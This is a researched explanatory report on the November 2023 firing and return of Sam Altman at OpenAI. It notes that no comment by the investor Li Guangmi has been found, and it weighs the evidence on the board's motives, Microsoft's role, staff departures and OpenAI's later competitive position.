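# Li Guangmi's commentary on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

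## Who is Li Guangmi, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman returned to the job, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The Chinese press followed the crisis closely and nicknamed it 宫斗 (palace intrigue) and 政变 (coup).

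Li Guangmi (李广密) is the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing investment and research firm, and often comments in Chinese on American AI companies. No statement by Li about the OpenAI board crisis has surfaced, either from the five days it lasted or from later.

### Li's public work

Li joined the technology team of the venture capital firm Sequoia China after graduating in 2015 and founded Shixiang in late 2019, according to F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, a machine-compiled investor profile from September 2026. Shixiang has between 11 and 50 staff. It buys stakes in large private technology companies, mostly at a late stage, with money from Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs who want to invest abroad.

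Most people who know Shixiang probably know it through Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), where it publishes its research for free. According to *海外独角兽*, Pod Engine's directory entry for the outlet's podcast, Overseas Unicorn published nearly 200 long studies covering more than 150 companies in about three years. The podcast began in March 2023 with a recording of a closed-door discussion of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, among Li and more than a dozen founders, researchers and investors. The episode's suggested reading included an Overseas Unicorn article on Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and another on AI safety and an OpenAI founder's predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Shixiang's writers were therefore covering OpenAI, Anthropic and AI safety eight months before the crisis.

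Li gives his own views mainly in conversation. The Global LLM Quarterly Report (全球大模型季报) is a recurring discussion of large language models between Li and Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business journalist who has worked for the magazine *Caijing* and for Tencent News. It runs on Zhang's interview podcast, where conversations last between two and seven hours, according to Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. Overseas Unicorn has carried several of the discussions on its own feed as joint episodes.

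Li also moderated the panel at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the model developer Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes the summit as a series of keynotes followed by a panel. The panelists were Tang Jie of Zhipu, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team, the computer scientist Yang Qiang, and Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent.

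### Where Li might have discussed the crisis

Li is most likely to have commented on the firing in the conversation with Zhang that Overseas Unicorn released on 5 January 2024, about six weeks after Altman's return. They discussed large models in 2023 and what 2024 would bring. The timestamped topic list, reproduced by Pod Engine, includes four turning points for AI in 2023, which companies could still join the race with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the cost of training the next generation of models, what investors had bet on with their enormous spending, open against closed models, and whether GPT-5 would arrive in 2024. The firing is not on the list, though it could have come up under the four turning points or in the part on why 2024 would be decisive for the Silicon Valley model companies.

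Pod Engine's summaries of the three joint episodes that followed are no more help, because they leave out the board, the firing and Altman's return. In April 2024 Li and Zhang discussed computing power, energy and open models. In June they discussed AI applications, the search company Perplexity and the delay of GPT-5, and in September they discussed reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and reward.

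Two other texts are easy to mistake for Li's opinion. One is a 2024 comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Shixiang team wrote collectively and the Chinese business site Huxiu carried. It discusses the two companies' direction in 2024, including their staff changes, models and products, and traces their differences to the founders' styles, the teams' technical taste and their commercial plans, among other things.

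The other is the transcript of the January 2026 panel in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next change of paradigm. Yao replied that OpenAI still had the best chance, even though commercialization had diluted some of its experimental character. Li's own remarks were nearly all questions. The main exception was an opening observation about 2025, that Silicon Valley companies had stopped chasing every direction at once and begun to specialise.

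Li may still have commented on the crisis. Much of Shixiang's output is on WeChat or in hours of audio, which web searches cover poorly, and a list of topics would leave out a passing remark. But crediting Li with a particular explanation of the crisis requires a recording or text, even if that explanation was current in Chinese at the time. *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("The ideals and reality behind OpenAI's turmoil"), a newspaper report of 27 November 2023 by 蔡, 马 and 秦 (2023), already presented the affair as a clash of ideas and a dispute over the company's route, with AI safety at issue. A Chinese commentator could have picked up that reading from the newspapers within the week.

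### What Shixiang owned

Li is an investor, and investors' holdings may bias their accounts of companies. F4 Fund says Shixiang has invested more than $1 billion in over twenty private technology companies, but names only four: ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and DeepSeek. It does not name OpenAI or Anthropic. Li has discussed a model portfolio of AI companies that includes Anthropic, but F4 Fund treats that as commentary, not as evidence of a stake.

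Because at least sixteen holdings are unnamed, this is weak evidence that Shixiang had no money in OpenAI. Altss' *Shixiang*, an entry in another investor database, lists AI labs among the firm's investment areas and says it invests partly through special-purpose vehicles, which pool several investors' money for a single deal. Public lists often omit such stakes.

The four known holdings include competitors of OpenAI. ByteDance makes Doubao, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT in China. DeepSeek also develops models, but Shixiang invested its 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million) only in mid-2026, so that stake could influence a later view of the crisis but not one from 2023. SpaceX is connected less directly, through its chief executive, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later started the rival company xAI, and then brought *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit that put much of the crisis on record.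 F4 Fund gives no purchase dates for ByteDance or SpaceX, so what Shixiang held in November 2023 is unknown.

### How OpenAI was set up in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large models require, and it capped investors' returns. The subsidiary ran the business, but the nonprofit's board controlled it and could dismiss the chief executive. The board's duty was to OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote on the board's members.

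OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes made a majority, so Sutskever and the three outsiders could remove Altman on their own.

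Microsoft was by far the largest backer, with about $13 billion committed. 蔡 and colleagues quote a description by OpenAI, dated 28 June 2023, that called the company fully independent and governed by the nonprofit, with Microsoft holding neither a board seat nor control. They also give Microsoft 49% of the shares, a misleading figure that many newspapers printed that month. OpenAI later clarified that Microsoft owned no equity in the ordinary sense and had a right to a share of the profits. Microsoft therefore had no formal say in whether Altman stayed, although it had put in most of the money.

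### The five days

Coinlive's *The whole story of OpenAI's coup*, a Chinese account of the first day, gives the following sequence. Altman spent Thursday 16 November at the business meetings around the APEC summit in San Francisco, and that day Sutskever texted him asking to talk at noon on Friday. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned on Thursday night that she would be taking over. When Altman opened a video link at noon on Friday 17 November, he found Sutskever there with the three outside directors. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Brockman got a text at 12:19 and a video link four minutes later, and heard on the call that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job as president. Much of this sequence comes from what Brockman posted that night, so it is one side's version, though the directors have not disputed the times.

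The board said in a public statement that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, and that it had lost confidence in him. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), a blog post from the same day, called this "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards. The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed, and the Columbia Journalism Review was still pointing this out at the end of the month. A later account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, summarises an extract from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey and describes conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances inside the company.

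The board named Murati interim chief executive with immediate effect. It also expected Brockman to stay. According to the announcement quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), he would give up the chairmanship but remain at the company and report to the chief executive. He resigned within hours. Three senior researchers left the same night, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Murati assured staff that the partnership with Microsoft would continue, and relayed that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, still had the utmost confidence in OpenAI. Nadella said publicly that day that Microsoft would continue to work with the company and, by 蔡 and colleagues' account, that he had not known about the firing beforehand.

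On Saturday 18 November, Altman, Brockman and others met at Altman's house and planned a replacement company called "Phoenix", according to the show notes reproduced in ai-news-9hr's *Greg Brockman interview* (2026). Altman was also negotiating with the board about coming back, but the talks broke down on Sunday 19 November. That night the directors replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. The newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* records the change in its summary of "five days of chaos". 蔡 and colleagues counted four chief executives in those five days, which is correct if one counts Altman twice.

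Late on Sunday 19 November, California time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team. He said he did not object to Altman returning to OpenAI, but that its governance had to change. On Monday, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed it.

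Sutskever was one of the signatories. He had delivered the news to Altman on Friday, and on Monday morning he wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." The notes to Brockman's interview describe this post as the moment that changed everything. That is the recollection of Brockman's side, but the vote count partly supports it, since Sutskever had cast one of only four votes.

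Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Accounts differ over the date because it was already 22 November in China and by universal time. Brockman also came back. With nearly the whole staff ready to leave, a new board of three members replaced the old one: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; the economist and former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained theirs at that point. Nadella called the change to the board a first essential step towards more stable governance. Altman formally became chief executive again on 29 November.

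## How did Li explain the firing, and does the later evidence agree?

Without a statement from Li, the evidence can't confirm or refute Li's view of Ilya Sutskever's motives, the other directors, or the part that safety, commercialization, trust or control played. Li's later conversations don't look like a promising source either. StationLM, a site that analyses podcasts, lists the topics of Li's December 2025 talk with Zhang Xiaojun, including a coming "AI war" between coalitions around OpenAI and Google, and online learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release.

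Within days of the firing, an explanation circulated in Chinese that OpenAI had split over safety and commercialization (turning research into products and revenue). This explanation can be checked against the evidence. The engineer Li Bojie (李博杰) wrote one early version, which is easy to misattribute to Li Guangmi because they share a surname.

### The contest over computing power

Li Bojie's *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023) first appeared on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and dates from 19 November, before Altman returned as CEO. Li Bojie introduced the dispute with "It is said", so the account was already hearsay when it was written.

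The argument starts from a shortage of GPUs, the chips that do the computing for large models. A company that develops these models needs GPUs both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. It can't quickly buy many more, so the GPUs serving customers are unavailable for research. Staff time is limited in much the same way.

Li Bojie divided OpenAI into two factions on this basis. Altman's business faction wanted more GPUs for ChatGPT and the GPTs Store, a planned marketplace for customised chatbots. Sutskever's research faction wanted them for GPT-5, agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and safety research.

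The shortage was real. On 14 November, three days before the firing, Altman announced that OpenAI was pausing new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. That July, the company had also promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team, co-led by Sutskever, that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves (Sichuan University Library, 2025, lecture slides).

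OpenAI's pledge was narrower than that, covering 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If its total capacity then grew fourfold, the pledge would amount to only 5% of it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. So computing power was something OpenAI's teams could have fought over, and Sutskever led one of those teams.

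However, the essay has problems as an account of the firing. It places investor representatives on the board, which had none. It also describes Sutskever as representing the technical team, but OpenAI's director of research resigned over the firing that night, and nearly all the staff later signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Finally, it lists GPT-5 among the safety-minded side's goals, although someone mainly worried about safety might well have preferred to train it more slowly. Li Bojie described something closer to a contest between research and products, in which safety was one of several claims on the research budget.

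Reporters in the United States found a similar conflict. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on 20 November that an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic* strongly supported the theory that the crisis came from deep disagreements over commercialization and speed versus safety research. Hao was already researching a book about OpenAI, so some of this reporting predated the firing. It is good evidence that people at OpenAI disagreed about these things, but weaker evidence about why the four directors voted as they did, since none of them had yet given a detailed explanation.

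### What Sutskever said under oath

Musk's lawyers deposed Sutskever on 1 October 2025 for *Musk v. OpenAI*. The deposition centres on a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever wrote in the autumn of 2023 and sent to the three outside directors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2025), a blog post that collects reactions to the testimony, the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he had thought Altman should be fired.

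Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He feared a leak, so he sent the memo in a form that would disappear. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

According to one interpretation that Mowshowitz quotes, Sutskever plotted with Mira Murati for over a year. Sutskever's testimony indicates that he had considered the firing for a year, but it doesn't show that the two spent that time planning it together. He said that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and he conceded that he had not checked some of the allegations with the people they concerned.

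*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary. The higher page count may include a second memo, which Sutskever wrote about Greg Brockman. According to the summary, Sutskever also used the memos to accuse Altman of deceiving executives and directors about internal safety protocols, and he told a director that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button". The summary is second-hand, but if it is accurate, this is the best evidence that safety mattered to Sutskever's decision. His complaint was about Altman's honesty, and he thought dishonesty was especially dangerous in someone who controlled this technology.

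The deposition also suggests that the supposed safety faction was divided after the firing. On Saturday 18 November, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which placed a strong emphasis on safety. Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever could not say which side had made the first approach. He recalled that Helen Toner was the director most in favour and that he was very unhappy about the idea. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger was a chance to put OpenAI in more cautious hands, so Sutskever's opposition suggests that this was not his main reason for removing Altman. However, he may simply have wanted OpenAI to survive as a separate company.

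Sutskever also criticized the board's process as rushed, which he put down to the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to cheer the firing or to feel strongly about it.

### Murati's part

Murati's role is less clear. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says she expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to directors, then documented his actions along with Toner and Sutskever. Keach Hagey, whose book extract it summarises, gives an example. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

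Murati's public account in March 2024 was more limited. Murati said that directors had asked for feedback about Altman, that Altman had already heard all of it directly, and that giving it did not mean supporting the board's decision. These accounts are compatible, because Murati, who signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, could have supplied much of the evidence without wanting the directors to use it as they did.

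Murati's own deposition was in the news during the trial in May 2026. *Mira Murati的证词揭开Sam Altman被罢免内幕* ("Mira Murati's testimony reveals the inside story of Sam Altman's removal") reposts a report on it from the technology site The Verge. The Chinese site added its own comment, which is not part of Murati's evidence, that the affair had exposed fundamental disagreements over safety, the speed of commercialization and the timetable for AGI. The 2023 reading was therefore still circulating in Chinese two and a half years later.

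### The outside directors' reasons

Several of the outside directors' complaints concerned safety procedures, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

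Another complaint, unrelated to safety, concerned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, which meant that OpenAI's investors would see none of the fund's profits. Altman maintained that he didn't benefit from it.

Toner explained the firing at length in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. That month, Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that senior leaders had told the board of "a toxic culture of lying" under Altman. They concluded that an AI company's self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

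In this account, commercialization was a pressure on the company's mission, not a dispute over GPUs. The directors could hold the company to that mission only if the chief executive told them the truth.

The directors were also struggling for control of the board. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six, and the remaining members could not agree on replacements. This made Sutskever's majority possible. That October, Toner co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman objected. *The New York Times* reported that Altman then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley called false. If an ally of Altman had taken Toner's seat, the board would have been split three against three.

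The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that about two days before the firing, Sutskever saw executives in a Slack channel discussing how to rid OpenAI of its associations with effective altruism, a movement critics linked to Toner and McCauley. His testimony makes it unlikely that this discussion turned him against Altman, though some observers thought it had. It may still have affected the timing.

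### Altman's reply and the law firm's review

On the night of the firing, Brockman wrote that he and Altman were shocked and still trying to work out what had happened. Altman has since accepted part of the blame, but not the charge of lying. In March 2024 he said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the matter with more grace. In January 2025 he described the firing as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included.

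The new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, a finding that Sichuan University Library also reports. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development and the company's finances as the cause. It found that the old directors had the right to fire Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

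Readers have reason to be wary of the review's findings. OpenAI paid for the review, and the two directors who oversaw it, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Outsiders can read only the summary of the review.

But people with different interests agreed that a safety dispute had not triggered the firing. Emmett Shear, whom the old board had hired as interim chief executive, wrote on 20 November 2023 that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff much the same two days earlier. In its own statement, the board mentioned only candour. It seems fairly safe to say that no particular model, product launch or safety decision set off the firing.

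The main possible exception is a reported letter about a project called Q*. Reuters reported on 22 November that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and that the letter was one factor in the firing. Sichuan University Library's slides date the letter to 14 November. Q* was apparently a model that could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Altman later called the matter an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that the project existed but doesn't show whether the letter influenced anyone. By the letter's reported date, Sutskever had long wanted Altman gone and had already sent his memo, so the letter isn't needed to explain the vote.

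The law firm's finding does not settle whether distrust of Altman mattered because of safety. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive without objecting to any single product, and still care about trust mainly because of what the company is building. Toner's account and the remark about the button both fit this description. Toner also took the mission literally enough to tell executives, according to Sutskever, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with it.

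The complaints about the Startup Fund and about Altman setting executives against each other would have troubled the board of any company, even one with harmless products. Adam D'Angelo, whose vote was as necessary as the others', has said very little in public about his reasons. Safety made the distrust more serious for Toner and probably for Sutskever, but we can only guess whether it did for the board as a whole.

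## What did Li say about Microsoft and OpenAI's lead, and what happened to both?

Li's views at the time on Microsoft and on OpenAI's lead are missing too, though others discussed both in November 2023. 蔡 and colleagues wondered whether Microsoft would seek a board seat after what they called Nadella's "perfect performance". Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, expected competitors to benefit.

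### Why the board gave way

The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman without consulting Microsoft. According to Tencent Technology, they hid the plan from Nadella because they did not want him to warn Altman. When Nadella phoned Adam D'Angelo for details, D'Angelo repeated the line about candour and would say little more.

But the directors couldn't run OpenAI without Microsoft's computers or OpenAI's own staff. Under partnership terms reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026), OpenAI moved its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies built AI supercomputers there together. Semafor reported on 18 November that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, a large part of which was in computing credits. In *The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI*, Charles Duhigg (2023) described Microsoft executives'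 plan to use the unpaid billions, if necessary, to get Altman reappointed and the directors replaced.

Microsoft could also have carried on without OpenAI for some time. Its licence covered OpenAI's existing models and excluded only AGI, so it could keep selling products built on GPT-4. According to Tencent Technology, it could sell them to more than a billion daily users, while ChatGPT had about 14 million. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data: "We are below them, above them, around them."

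Microsoft's job offers made the staff's threat believable. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who came over from OpenAI. On 20 November, *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) described the move as though it had already happened, but it never did.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring. The firing put the sale in doubt, and the shares would have been worth far less if the staff left. The letter could still have been sincere, since the directors had given employees no explanation they could accept and many were loyal to Altman. But the 700 signatures don't necessarily show that 700 employees thought Altman was honest. The sale eventually closed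 in February 2024, at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

Business Insider later reported that many signatories did not want to work at Microsoft. The threat was therefore partly a bluff, but it would have been dangerous for the directors to test it.

If everyone who signed had left, OpenAI would have kept its name, models, contracts and ChatGPT, which had about 100 million weekly users, but it would have had fewer than 70 employees. Patel and Nishball called this an OpenAI "rump state". Microsoft would have had a licence to the same models and most of the people who knew how to improve them.

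Merger talks with Anthropic did not give the directors a way to end the crisis. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei refused both to run OpenAI and to merge the companies, according to a history of Anthropic that Huxiu carried in December 2026. The same history mentions a Microsoft veto that had undermined OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to AGI and start helping it. If the veto covered mergers, Microsoft could have blocked the Anthropic deal even if Amodei had agreed.

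The directors wanted more oversight of the technology, but holding out would probably have reduced it, because most of OpenAI's researchers would have gone to work for Microsoft, which had no nonprofit above it.

### What Microsoft got

On 29 November 2023 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board, who could attend meetings and see confidential information. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, citing the new board's progress. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were looking at the partnership by then, which may better explain the decision.

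Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. That fits the crisis well, since Microsoft could not prevent the firing but did a great deal to reverse it. Musk made a stronger claim in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in Oakland on 28 April 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had become a closed commercial platform under deep Microsoft control. He sought $150 billion from the two companies.

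On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, a company that issues ordinary shares but also has a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors. In their joint announcement the companies gave these terms:

- Microsoft owned about 27% of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.
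- If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Previously the board decided alone.
- OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts.

The companies loosened the arrangement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider, and a cap now limits the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft until 2030. The Information put OpenAI's saving at $97 billion.

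Microsoft has done very well financially from its investment of about $13 billion. But it has lost exclusivity, and it has diversified too, agreeing in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The crisis probably made both companies warier of depending on each other, but they had other reasons to change the terms. OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build, and OpenAI's newer investors wanted ordinary shares.

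### Who left OpenAI

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI at almost the same time in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic that month. OpenAI dissolved their safety team. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) connected the turmoil to the previous November. Of all the later departures, Sutskever's has the clearest link to the crisis, because he had voted out a chief executive who then came back. Leike complained about priorities and computing power, and might have left even without the firing.

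In the 2024 comparison that Huxiu carried, two Shixiang analysts writing as Cage and hanbo gave two opinions on how much Sutskever's exit mattered. Sutskever had set OpenAI's direction, but some people thought the company now knew where it was going and could manage without him. Jakub Pachocki, a central figure in GPT-4, succeeded him as chief scientist.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who pioneered the use of human feedback to train its models, had joined Leike at Anthropic in August. Cage and hanbo wrote that with both of them there, Anthropic practically knew OpenAI's research plans. They also listed at least four more researchers who had made the same move.

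That August 环球网 (Huanqiu), a Chinese news site, counted only two of OpenAI's eleven founders still active there, Altman and Wojciech Zaremba. Brockman was on leave and returned in November. Although OpenAI had lost many senior people, it was growing quickly. Cage and hanbo counted more than 1,600 staff, up from 770 in 2023, including 460 who had joined in the previous three months. About 400 were researchers.

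Some of those who left OpenAI founded companies, but neither Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence nor Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab has displaced it. Safe Superintelligence had reached a valuation of $32 billion by April 2025, according to Sichuan University Library's account of its funding. Murati started Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI in September 2024. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) cast doubt on such ventures because competing at the frontier takes enormous computing power, access to data and years of losses.

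The movement has gone both ways. Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI researcher and a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the startup in the summer of 2026. Her return to OpenAI was reported within days, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), which describes the leading labs as a connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool.

More senior staff left OpenAI around the start of 2026. Ten current and former employees described resources moving from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). This sounds much like the 2023 complaint that research was losing out to products, but this time OpenAI was also under heavy pressure from Google and Anthropic.

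### What happened to OpenAI's lead

OpenAI was well ahead when the board fired Altman. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the longest lead of any model on the capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and Cage and hanbo considered it the first model to surpass GPT-4. They wrote that, as of September 2024, no other company's model had beaten Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at coding and complex reasoning.

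According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), ChatGPT's head start made OpenAI look unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook it. The top position has changed hands often since. In November 2025 alone, by Willison's count, it passed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and then Claude Opus 4.5.

In 2026 Anthropic caught up commercially as well. Zhang Lunke and colleagues (2026), analysts at the Chinese broker Guosen Securities, cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that in the first quarter Anthropic would add more annualised revenue than OpenAI for the first time. In May, The Information ran the headline *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Beats OpenAI*. Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq before OpenAI and raised $93.5 billion, a record for any stock market, according to Huxiu.

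The models themselves are closer. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the top two places. 钛媒体's *AI行业告别“最强模型”崇拜* ("The AI industry says goodbye to worship of the 'strongest model'") reported that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting ("Claude Fable 5.2 (max)"), and the model roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI is still among the best two or three developers, but it no longer has the lead it had in 2023.

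The crisis did give rivals an opening. The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend after the firing. In *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, Kantrowitz (2023) saw a chance for Anthropic to step out of OpenAI's shadow. Some of those customers may have stayed, and the later loss of researchers to Anthropic can't have helped OpenAI.

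But much of what closed the gap was under way before November 2023. Google had merged its two main AI labs that April. By the end of October, Amazon and Google had agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic. Claude 3 Opus came out four months after the crisis, so the work behind it must have started earlier. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020. Huxiu's history recounts that in November 2022 OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in two weeks because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. The writer Gwern Branwen asks in *Is OpenAI OK?* whether rapid growth and the crisis had made the company lose its edge, but first had doubts about it because of the Anthropic departures.

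Zhang Lunke and colleagues give most of the credit to Amodei's technical judgment. Anthropic concentrated on programming. Over the following two years the field took up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and programming suited it especially well. Willison notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 on this method, so the method alone can't explain Anthropic's gains. Anthropic's early focus on programming may explain them, along with some luck about which area would benefit most.

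### Li's later view of the leading companies

Only an outline of Li's own assessments is available. The topic list for the January 2024 conversation puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together at the front. On 24 December 2025, Li predicted an "AI War", which in StationLM's listing had only two camps, OpenAI's and Google's. Gemini 3 had come out five weeks earlier, and many other observers were also ranking Google higher. Anthropic's place in this contest is unclear from the episode's listed topics.
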